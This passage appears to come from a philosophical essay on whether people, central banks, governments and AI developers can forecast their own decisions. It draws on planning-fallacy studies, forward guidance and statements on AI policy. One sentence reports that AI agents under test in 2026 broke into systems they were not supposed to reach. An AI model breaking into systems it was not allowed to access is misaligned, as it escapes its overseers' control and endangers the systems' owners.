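Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The 33 students who submitted within the next two semesters had expected to take 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than 30 per cent of the students submitted by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by that date.

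The forecasts were biased but still informative. Students who named later dates tended to finish later, and the correlation between forecast and result was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Someone who knew about the bias could have predicted the finishing dates fairly well by adding three weeks to each forecast.

A second experiment is more relevant to the philosophical question, because the students gave a degree of confidence as well as a date. Each of 104 students described a school project and some other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. On average, they were 74 per cent sure of finishing the school project by the date they named, and 37 per cent did. For the other tasks the figures were 70 and 43 per cent. If these percentages expressed credences, they were far too high. Students who knew that the researchers would check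 their accuracy were as optimistic as the others, so the students probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

People can't simply choose when they will finish a project, as they can choose to order the red. A printer can break, or a student may learn only halfway through how hard the project is, so some of the error may come from misjudging the world rather than oneself. But 62 of the school projects had a deadline, and 81 per cent of those students met it, while only 39 per cent met their own earlier date. Apparently most of them could finish on time when they had to, but they misjudged how soon they would get down to work.

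### Plans and past experience

In another experiment, 78 students thought aloud while they made their forecasts. About 71 per cent of their remarks were about how they would do the project, 3 per cent about what might go wrong, and only 7 per cent about similar projects in the past. This gives some support to Moran and to Liu and Price, who hold that people normally answer the question of what they will do by thinking about what to do.

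Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments. A third group recalled this too, but also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. Another 123 students, the observers, then each predicted when one member of the first group would finish, after reading that person's own prediction along with their plans, past record or both.

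| Forecast made by | Days forecast | Days taken | Average error in either direction | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, with no reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Students who recalled their record | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Students who applied their record | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |
| Observers of the students with no reminder | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 days | 66–71% |

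Recalling the past made no significant difference to people's forecasts. Applying it to the forecasts removed the optimism, so people can use evidence about themselves when they are required to. But the average error stayed at about two days, because more of the forecasts were now too late.

The observers were no more accurate than the students. They were too pessimistic by about as much as the students were too optimistic, and their average error was larger, though the difference was not statistically significant. The students met the observers' dates more often than their own mainly because the observers' dates were later. An editor who needs a date she can count on would do better to ask an observer, but an observer has no clear advantage if she wants the most likely date.

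The students' past record would have been a worse guide than their own forecasts. They said they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies about 5.7 days for an assignment due in one week and 12.7 days for one due in two. On average, they forecast 3.9 and 7.9 days and actually took 4.3 and 9.1. This was only one short task, and they may have remembered their record badly. Still, the waiter's count of past evenings isn't automatically a better guide than the diner's own opinion.

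### Generosity and good intentions

Observers seem to predict how well people will behave more accurately than those people do themselves. People typically believe that they are more likely than their peers to be kind and generous. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, point out that this belief is suspect, but that people might be either overrating themselves or underrating everybody else. An article in The Psychologist reports that people forecast their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. On this account, the diner has a fair idea of how many customers will leave a large tip but overestimates her own chances of leaving one.

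This is likely because she can feel her own good intentions but not theirs. The psychologists Koehler and Poon argued in 2006 that people predict what they will do by starting from the strength of their present intention, and that they give it too much weight. A strong intention is evidence that a person will act, but it is little help in predicting whether she will remember, be tired, or find the shop shut.

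Listing such obstacles is probably not enough to correct the error. In 2014, Poon, Koehler and Buehler found that people admit that circumstances can affect whether they carry out an intention, but still don't reduce the weight they give to the intention. The researchers also tested whether a statistical model could make more accurate predictions than people did themselves by giving more weight to the obstacles they anticipated, and found no evidence that it could.

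This error can lead people to go without useful reminders. In Wudarzewski's experiments, reported in *Great Expectations*, people typically benefited from reminders but undervalued them when deciding whether to pay for them. The forgetful man who intends to post his bills is unusual in knowing that he will forget. Most people in his position would trust their intention and not leave a note on the door.

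Asking people what they will do can still be useful. Osberg (1986) describes a group of psychologists who had come to think that people's own assessments and predictions could be more valid than traditional ways of predicting behaviour. This is compatible with a large bias in those predictions, as the thesis students show.

### Whether asking changes the act

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 49 per cent predicted that they would. When the group was later asked to do it, 31 per cent agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction. The predicted rate was much too high, but making a prediction apparently made people more likely to agree, which reduced the error. Sherman called such errors self-erasing.

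In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported a similar result for voting. Students who were asked whether they would vote in the next day's election were more likely to vote than students who were not asked. Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment in 2003 and did not find the effect. In their 2016 review, *The question-behaviour effect*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues combined eight tests on voting and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero.

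Reviews of this kind express an effect as the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If half of the people who weren't asked perform an act, an effect of 0.24 means about 60 per cent of those who were asked perform it, and 0.07 means about 53 per cent do. On the same scale, Sherman's result for the Cancer Society is about 1.3.

No later average is close to that. The table compares the review by Wilding and colleagues with an earlier review by largely the same team, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015).

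| | Wood and colleagues | Wilding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 116 | 94 |
| Participants | 54,985 | 116,087 |
| Average effect | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average after allowing for unpublished studies | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Questions that ask for a prediction | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Both teams found signs of publication bias. Small studies with large effects were more common than small studies with small effects, as one would expect if researchers didn't publish disappointing results. A standard correction, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back, reduced the average effect by more than a third in the first review and by nearly half in the second.

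The quality of the studies matters as much. The 27 tests that Wilding and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias gave an average effect of 0.07, and the other 67 gave 0.20. In seven studies, researchers calculated the effect in two ways. It was 0.42 when they counted only the people who had answered the questions, but 0.08 when they counted everyone they had meant to question. People who return a questionnaire about giving blood are probably already keener to give blood, so the first method counts their existing enthusiasm as an effect of the questions.

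The other reviews disagree similarly about the size of the effect. Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question-behavior effect*, considered only randomised trials on health and found an effect of 0.09. Spangenberg and colleagues (2016) also included other designs and other kinds of behaviour, and found 0.28. The safest conclusion is that asking changes what people do, but on average by very little. Even a small change can cause problems in medical research, because a questionnaire that affects behaviour can bias a trial, as Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) point out in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*. McFadden and Finney (2023), in *Double Dosing*, found the effect in a randomised trial of people taking tests, and asking twice worked no better than asking once.

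Averages may hide cases where the effect is larger. Wood and colleagues found that asking people to predict their behaviour influenced it more than asking what they intended, for which the average effect was 0.12. But when they considered many features of the studies together, the ones that stood out were whether the act was socially desirable, whether it was easy, and whether the participants were students. For risky or undesirable acts, the average was −0.05, which is no reliable effect. So Sherman may have picked a favourable case, since most people would like to be the sort of person who collects for a charity.

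### How a forecast can move the forecaster

Many forecasts change events because other people hear them, as when a bank fails after someone predicts that it will. Here the forecaster may be the only person whose behaviour changes. She doesn't have to worry about disappointing an audience, although that may sometimes play a part. Wood and colleagues found that the effect was about the same whether people answered an experimenter in person or filled in a form. (Wilding and colleagues found a larger effect for questions asked face to face than for questions sent by post, so the matter isn't closed.)

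Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why predicting an act affects whether people do it. Predicting it may remind people of their favourable opinion of it, make them uncomfortable about falling short of what they have just said, or involve mentally rehearsing it, so that it later seems easier or more likely. Wood and colleagues tested these explanations indirectly, by rating how strongly each should have operated in each study, and found little support for any of them. Velleman's proposal that people want to do what they expect of themselves would also explain Sherman's result. But if that desire were strong, merely asking a question should have an effect much larger than 0.07.

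In Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment, students who had to apply their past record to their forecasts predicted that they would finish a day and a half later than students who had no reminder, but the two groups finished at almost the same time. This gives another reason for caution, because it shows that people can change a forecast considerably without changing what they do. The experiment doesn't show how being asked for a forecast affects what people do, since all of these students made one.

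### Why such forecasts are hard to score

In an invented example, a charity asks 100 people whether they will volunteer on Saturday. Fifty say yes, and 30 turn up. Another 100 people are chosen in the same way but not asked, and 10 of them turn up.

The first group forecast 50 per cent and the result was 30, so it overestimated itself by 20 percentage points. But being asked seems to have accounted for 20 of those 30 points. If the group was forecasting what it would have done without being asked, it was wrong by 40 points. Someone planning how many sandwiches to make needs the first figure, while someone studying how well people know themselves may want the second.

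Asking people to predict their own behavior can also raise their individual accuracy without teaching them anything about themselves. Suppose that all 30 volunteers had said yes. Then 30 of the 50 people who said yes were right, as were all 50 who said no, which makes 80 correct answers out of 100. Now suppose that nobody had asked them, that the same 50 would have said yes, and that only 10 people, all among those 50, would have turned up. Their unspoken answers would have been right in 60 cases, so asking the question improved their accuracy by 20 points. Nobody could check the figure of 60, because people who aren't asked don't give an answer.

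If the size of the forecast also affects the result, the most accurate forecast may not be the most useful one. Let x be the proportion of people who say yes, and suppose that the proportion who turn up is 0.1 + 0.4x. This fits the example, since it gives 10 per cent when x is 0 and 30 per cent when x is 0.5. A forecast is exactly right only if

x = 0.1 + 0.4x,

so x = 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent. A group that forecast 17 per cent would get a perfect score, and 17 people would turn up. The group that forecast 50 per cent was badly wrong, but it sent 13 more volunteers. The charity should prefer the worse forecasters.

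Scoring someone's predictions of her own choices can also affect both the predictions and the choices. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability she gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event she can't affect, such as rain, her best policy is to state her real credence. But if she is the diner, predicting whether she will order the red, she can affect the result. If she says 2/3 and orders the red, her score is (1 − 2/3)², or about 0.11. If she orders the white, it is (0 − 2/3)², or about 0.44, so she has a motive to order the red. She can do even better by saying that she is certain to order the red and then ordering it, for a perfect score of 0. The rule works like one of Spohn's bets, because she does better by settling on an act and sticking to it than by honestly reporting that she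 is undecided.

If a diner seals a forecast of her order in an envelope, other people can't react to it, but she still knows what she wrote. Comparing diners who were asked for a forecast with diners who weren't is better, but it works only for groups, because nobody can find out what a particular diner would have ordered if she hadn't been asked. A third method is to have an observer forecast a diner's order without telling her. That forecast can't influence her, and if it is as accurate as her own, she probably had no special insight into what she would choose.

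How much this matters depends on how much the question changes what people do. With an effect of 0.07, about 11 of the 100 people the charity asked would have turned up, rather than 30. A forecast of 50 per cent would then be clearly wrong, and the choice between the two calculations would hardly matter. The problem is more serious when the forecaster has full control over the act and a reason to care about her score, as governments and companies often do when they forecast their own decisions.

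## Governments that forecast their own decisions

A central bank that forecasts its own interest rate is forecasting its own later decision. Ministers do the same when they say whether they will bring in a law. People rely on such statements when they choose mortgages and plan factories. Organisations are also harder to analyse than the diner, because it isn't obvious who is deliberating.

### Whether a board can predict itself

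The strong thesis applies to a board only if the board itself is an agent that deliberates. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that many organisations are agents, since they have goals and views about the world, and act on those views to achieve their goals. List writes in *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of the book, that good social science often has to ascribe goals and views to groups as well as to individuals, although group agency still has "individualistic" foundations.

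A group's view can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose the three members of a central bank's board all agree that they should raise the interest rate only if inflation is rising and a higher rate would slow it.

| | Is inflation rising? | Would a higher rate slow it? | Raise the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
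| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board should raise the rate if it votes on the two reasons, but it won't if it votes directly on the rate. It therefore needs a procedure for combining its members' opinions, and anyone forecasting its decision has to know the procedure as well as the opinions. The day before the meeting, each member may know how she will vote even though the board hasn't decided anything. A member who thinks a rise is 60 per cent likely is predicting her colleagues' votes, which Levi doesn't object to. The strong thesis concerns the board's own credence about what it will decide, if it has one.

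Hájek calls the thesis especially implausible for groups, a point he credits to Aidan Lyon. He is answering people who say that nobody can view an act as a chooser and as a forecaster at the same time, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and as a rabbit at once. A board has no experiences, so it has nothing like seeing the drawing one way or the other. This is a good answer to anyone who bases the thesis on what deliberation feels like, but Levi does not base it on that. He would say that a board certain to leave the rate alone has nothing to vote on, and this argument seems to apply to a board as well as it does to a diner.

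Organisations can also have some people predict a decision and others make it, as the modular reading supposes that different parts of one mind do. The bank's economists may tell the board that it is 80 per cent likely to raise the rate. Members can use this figure to plan the press conference, but they can't use it to decide how to vote, just as the diner couldn't use the waiter's slip to choose her wine.

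The division breaks down when the people who write the forecast also make the decision. A board member may believe that a rate rise is 60 per cent likely but notice that if the bank announced 90 per cent, lenders would raise their rates at once, achieving some of what the rise was meant to achieve. The published figure is then partly a policy tool. It may also make her reluctant to vote against her own forecast later, because she would look foolish.

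A board that tried to obey the strong thesis would have to give up more than its interest rate forecast. Suppose it thinks that inflation has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the target if it raises the rate, and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it also puts the overall chance at 30 per cent, the formula for the traveller's worried wife gives its credence in raising the rate:

(0.3 − 0.6) / (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.75.

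A central bank that assigned no probabilities to its own choices could publish only conditional forecasts, which describe what will happen to inflation if the bank makes a stated choice. The Bank of England comes close to this. Its main inflation forecast assumes that the interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect. Readers still learn something about the Bank's plans, because if the forecast shows inflation missing the target, they infer that the Bank expects to depart from that path.

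### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Central banks set a very short-term interest rate, but the cost of a mortgage or a business loan depends largely on what lenders expect that rate to be over several years. A central bank can therefore influence borrowing today by talking about its future decisions, a practice economists call forward guidance. Forward guidance matters most when the rate is near zero and the bank can't cut it much further.

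In December 2008, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, said it anticipated exceptionally low rates "for some time". In March 2009 this became "an extended period", in August 2011 at least until mid-2013, and in January 2012 "late 2014". Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, pointed out that "late 2014" could mean two things. The committee might be forecasting a weak economy and saying that it would respond as usual. Or it might be promising to keep rates low even after the economy had recovered enough for it to raise them. They called the first Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, and the second Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

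The two readings should have opposite effects. A builder deciding whether to start a block of flats has a reason to wait if he hears a forecast of a weak economy until late 2014, but a reason to begin if he hears a promise of low interest rates during the recovery. So a committee that wants to encourage building may do harm if people mistake its promise for a forecast.

One of the paper's authors, Charles Evans, attended the committee's meetings as president of the Chicago Fed. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it may be tempting just to ask him what "late 2014" meant, but it considers only what researchers can learn from public information. The economists therefore had to work out from market prices what kind of statement the committee had made, even though Evans was a member.

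Campbell and colleagues first looked at how the prices of interest rate futures, which are bets on future rates, moved when the committee published a statement. They separated surprises about the current rate from surprises about later rates, and compared the latter with changes in professional forecasts between February 1994 and June 2007. News of higher future rates went with forecasts of less unemployment and more inflation, the opposite of what forecasters should have expected if a statement revealed only that the committee had become stricter. The researchers concluded that forecasters took such statements partly as news about the economy, so the guidance had a large Delphic component. Their results after 2007 were similar but too imprecise for firm conclusions.

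They also found that a simple rule relating the interest rate to inflation and unemployment described what people expected of the Fed very well between 1996 and 2007. Expectations for a year ahead typically differed from the rule by only 0.09 percentage points. As they note, such regularity need not reflect a commitment. But a bank that always does what it forecast has the same record as one that always keeps its promises, and the two differ only when the bank would prefer to do something else.

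### The temptation to break a promise

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this temptation in a 1977 paper on what economists now call time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out later.

Suppose a central bank in a slump promises to keep its rate at zero for a year longer than it otherwise would. If people believe the promise, they spend more now, which is worth 10 to the country. The low rate will cause inflation in the extra year that costs the country 4, so making and keeping the promise is worth 6. But by the time the extra year arrives, the country already has the 10, so the bank only weighs the 4 against the reputation it would lose by breaking the promise. If that loss is only 1, the bank will break the promise. People can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the bank or spend more, and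 the country never gets the 10. If the loss is 5, the bank will keep the promise, so people can rely on it and the country gains 6.

Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same structure, since the payment depends on what you intend at midnight and you have no reason to drink the toxin at noon. Odysseus had a rope to hold him to his plan, but Campbell and colleagues say that a central bank has only its reputation for accuracy and honesty. An earlier draft of their paper, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* by Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), traces the temptation to break a promise to the bank's own rule, which describes how it prefers to behave. If a committee with weak resolve forecast its own decision honestly, it would have to say that it will probably give in, and saying so would destroy the promise.

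Evans proposed that the Fed limit its promise by keeping its rate near zero only until either unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected inflation rose above 3 per cent. The second condition limits how much inflation the Fed would have to tolerate to keep its promise, and so its temptation to break it. In December 2012 the Fed adopted a version with thresholds of 6.5 and 2.5 per cent. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, later estimated that the Fed's early guidance did worse than following a rule would have, but that its Odyssean guidance from late 2011 appears to have increased economic activity and brought inflation closer to target. Both estimates depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise.

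### How the forecasts turned out

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has published a forecast of its own interest rate since 2007. The board that sets the rate also adopts the forecast, so this is a clear case of a group predicting its own acts. In early 2011 the board forecast a rate above 3 per cent by the start of 2014, but the actual rate at that point was 0.75 per cent. In February 2022 the board expected to keep the rate at zero until the second half of 2024, but raised it eleven weeks later. The rate reached 4 per cent in September 2023, and by the second half of 2024 the board was cutting it.

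The Federal Reserve's interest rate projections, which began in January 2012, are less clearly a group's forecast of itself. Each policymaker marks the rate she would consider appropriate at the end of each of the next few years, and the Fed publishes the marks without names. The committee doesn't vote on the marks, which show what each member thinks it *should* do if the economy develops as she expects. A member who usually loses votes might give a very different figure for what it *will* do. Newspapers nevertheless report the middle mark as the Fed's forecast.

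| Forecast | For the end of | Forecast rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riksbank, February 2022 | 2022 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Fed (middle mark), December 2014 | 2015 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Fed (middle mark), December 2015 | 2016 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Fed (middle mark), December 2021 | 2022 | 0.9% | 4.4% |

(The actual figures for the Fed are the middle of its target range.)

These are some of the worst years. In 2022 both banks misjudged inflation, but once they saw it, they responded much as anyone who knew their habits would have expected, so these years don't show that central bankers lack insight into themselves. A central bank seems to know fairly well what it would do in given circumstances, but not which circumstances it will face. Honours students finishing a thesis may have the opposite trouble, since they know the deadline but misjudge when they will start.

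The banks also tried to keep people from relying too heavily on the figures. The Riksbank regularly called its path a forecast and not a promise. Jerome Powell, chairman of the Fed, said in 2021 that the marks were "not a great forecaster of future rate moves". Such warnings don't always work. The Reserve Bank of Australia had said it did not expect to raise its rate before 2024, but it began raising it in May 2022. Its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had borrowed because of that guidance, while pointing out that they had missed its conditions. The bank's guidance was a forecast by the tests that separated the lodger's order from his prediction, but many borrowers still felt they had a right to complain.

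The Bank of England's guidance of August 2013 combined a forecast with something close to a commitment. Unemployment was 7.8 per cent, and the Bank said it would not raise its rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent, unless inflation or risks to financial stability justified it. It also forecast that unemployment would not fall that far until 2016. The fall took only about six months, and the Bank replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance in February 2014.

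The forecast was badly wrong, but the Bank kept its word. It had never said it would raise the rate once unemployment reached 7 per cent, and it didn't raise it until November 2017, after cutting it in 2016. But many people had combined the threshold with the forecast and concluded that the rate wouldn't rise before 2016. When the governor, Mark Carney, suggested in June 2014 that an increase might come sooner than markets expected, and later seemed less sure, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". His complaint was understandable, but he was treating the unemployment forecast as part of the Bank's promise.

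### Britain's frontier AI bill

Statements about AI policy have a shorter record, and few of them contain numbers. In its June 2024 manifesto, the British Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, Labour was more cautious in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, and said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come the following year. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it by at least another year to prepare a more comprehensive bill.

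By 2026, ministers were answering questions about the bill by describing other regulation. In February, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in a written answer that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His answer leaves room for a law on the few most powerful systems but doesn't mention one. In July, a minister in the House of Lords replied to a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

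That summer Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. AI agents under test at several organisations also broke into systems they were not supposed to reach. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to the House of Commons on 7 September, described these incidents and listed the government's measures, including a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services and £115 million for two new programmes. It did not mention a frontier AI bill. It said that existing security practice would have "almost certainly prevented these incidents", and that the government "will consider" whether protections for increasingly autonomous systems need strengthening.

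A government that says "We will consider" predicts that it will deliberate, but not what it will decide. Narayan (2026) went a little further in a letter of 23 September to the chairman of a Commons committee, saying that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This is almost Levi's weak thesis, with every option still a serious possibility. The statement may have been perfectly accurate, but a company could not tell from it whether to prepare for a new law. A government can also make other people's forecasts easier by ruling an option out. When the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, and that it was therefore unlikely to become law.

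In October the language became firmer. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The headline of Woollacott's (2026) report, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, described the speech as a promise. Some of it was fairly specific. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, ministers would amend the cyber bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The sentence about legislation was much less specific, because the government itself would judge what was necessary.

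Other people still regarded the 2024 promise as binding. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that members of the House of Lords were frustrated that the comprehensive legislation promised under Starmer had not appeared. Burnham could say that he never made that promise, but whether it still bound his government may depend on whether a government is an agent in its own right. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether corporate entities could bear responsibility themselves, not only through their members. If they can, a change of prime minister doesn't release a government from its commitments any more than a new manager releases a shop from its orders. That seems right for treaties and debts. It is less clear for a manifesto promise, which is made by a party, although in this case the same party was still in office.

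On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee asked for an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. MPs were still asking for what the manifesto had promised more than two years earlier.

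Burnham came closer to a change of policy on 30 November. He had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he calls that day "the start of a new conversation about AI" and quotes a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that companies are using AI to build their next models. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, and the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He can decide to hold the committee's meetings, but a compact depends on other governments, so he can only aim for one and forecast whether it will be agreed. Two days later,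 LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reported his view that AI had become more and more pressing in his four months in office. That is a reason to decide differently, and he may yet do so, but it does not commit him to introducing a bill.

### Brussels and the clock

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In July 2025 a group of large European companies asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to "stop the clock" for two years. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day.

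In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay those duties because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It delayed the first group of high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028.

The companies had asked what the Commission was going to do, so almost everyone would have heard Regnier's answer as a decision. He spoke in the present tense, though, and his words could be defended as a true description of the position that day. A month earlier, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen had said that she would not rule out postponing parts of the law if the standards weren't ready. Her statement was more useful to a company making plans because it named the condition that later led to the delay.

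A regulator that sets a deadline faces much the same temptation as a central bank that makes a promise. Before the deadline, it wants companies to believe the date is firm, because those that expect a delay will stop preparing. If many are unprepared as the date approaches, enforcing it becomes disruptive and postponing it looks sensible. The companies that prepared on time then bear an expense that their competitors avoided. The Commission may have been sincere in July 2025, but it could be expected to deny a delay whether or not one was likely, so its denial was weak evidence about what would happen.

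### Washington and the brakes

In September 2026 Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* quotes his post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The post is an opinion about what AI needs, but the remark about brakes could be a forecast or an intention. According to LBC, he was worried that slowing down would hand an advantage to Chinese firms. That is a reason not to brake rather than evidence that the country won't, so on Anscombe's test he was expressing an intention.

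Trump also has only partial control over the result. He can refuse to issue orders and can veto bills, but Congress may override a veto, states pass their own laws, and companies may slow down on their own. It is also unclear what counts as a brake. In the same month, he signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with six companies, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that his administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. An investor could reasonably conclude that Trump did not intend a general slowdown, but it would be rash to conclude that the government would leave the companies alone.

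The table applies the four tests to one statement from each stage of the British story and to the other two governments.

| Statement | What would show it mistaken | Who may complain | What would change it | Speaker's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, 2024: "binding regulation" | Nothing; having no law is a failure to act | Voters who relied on it | A new decision, which the party would have to justify | High, with a majority in the Commons |
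| Narayan, September 2026: "We will consider" | Nothing; failing to consider it would be a failure to act | Parliament, if nobody considers it | A new decision | Full |
| Narayan, October 2026: "We will legislate wherever necessary" | Very little, since the government judges necessity | Parliament, but with little to point to | A new view of what is necessary | High |
| European Commission, July 2025: "There is no pause" | As a description, a pause already agreed; as a decision, nothing done later | Companies that relied on the original dates | A new decision | Over its proposals, but not over their adoption |
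| Trump, September 2026: no "brakes" | Nothing he does later, if it states an intention | Hardly anyone, unless he gave companies an assurance | A new decision | Over federal orders, but not over Congress, states or companies |

None of these five statements is a plain self-forecast, and none comes with a probability. The weak point of the October promise is its condition, "wherever necessary", which has no figure and no outside judge. The Bank of England's 2013 guidance was also conditional, but it named an unemployment figure, and the Office for National Statistics measured unemployment rather than the Bank, so anyone could see when the condition had been met. The Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, the first being that unacceptable harms and risk thresholds had not been defined. It said that ministers should decide what risks society ought to accept. A minister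 who did so could say what circumstances would lead the government to legislate without having to guess how likely they were.

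## AI developers that forecast their own conduct

The AI companies that ministers might regulate also say what they will do, and they give dates more often than ministers do. A date may be a target or a forecast, and the same sentence can be read either way.

### A target with a date

In October 2025 OpenAI said on a livestream that it wanted an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher." The Information called the two dates a "very specific prediction" by Altman's colleague Jakub Pachocki. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the company was "tracking toward" both, a weaker claim than the headline makes.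 Within a day or so, the press had presented the same announcement as a goal, a prediction and something close to a fact.

Targets and forecasts call for different plans. A sales manager may set her team a target she thinks they have a 40 per cent chance of reaching, because a hard target makes people work. She isn't being dishonest, but anyone who mistakes her target for a forecast will order too much stock. OpenAI gave no probability of meeting either target date, so its readers had to guess how ambitious the targets were.

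On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of its evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how good the agents are.

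The figures on success are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. That is compatible with the definition, since interns need direction too. But four to eight hours is much less than a few days, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts "still preliminary". The claim may well be true, but because OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and did the measuring, it would have been hard for an outsider to show that it had missed the target.

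The second target, an automated researcher by March 2028, leaves OpenAI as much room. Altman said in 2025 that the company would "define what that means", and OpenAI now reports "strong progress" towards the date. Meeting it depends partly on what OpenAI chooses to do, because the company says that whether to proceed must depend on its ability to keep the system under human control. If the date passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI may have misjudged how hard the problem was, or it may have decided to stop.

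### The probability hidden in a timeline

The same is true of any developer's timeline, and sometimes a reader can work out what the developer must think of its own future choices. In an invented example, a firm puts the chance that it will have a certain capability by 2028 at 60 per cent. It adds that the chance is 80 per cent if it keeps scaling up its models and 30 per cent if it pauses. The formula that gave the traveller's credence in going to Iraq gives the firm's credence that it will keep scaling:

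(0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6.

The firm's figures therefore imply a 40 per cent chance that it will pause, even if nobody there has discussed the question. The match with the published 60 per cent is a coincidence. Other forecasts, combined with the same two conditional figures, would imply quite different conduct.

| Published chance of the capability by 2028 | Implied chance that the firm keeps scaling | Implied chance that it pauses |
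|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 80% | 20% |
| 78% | 96% | 4% |

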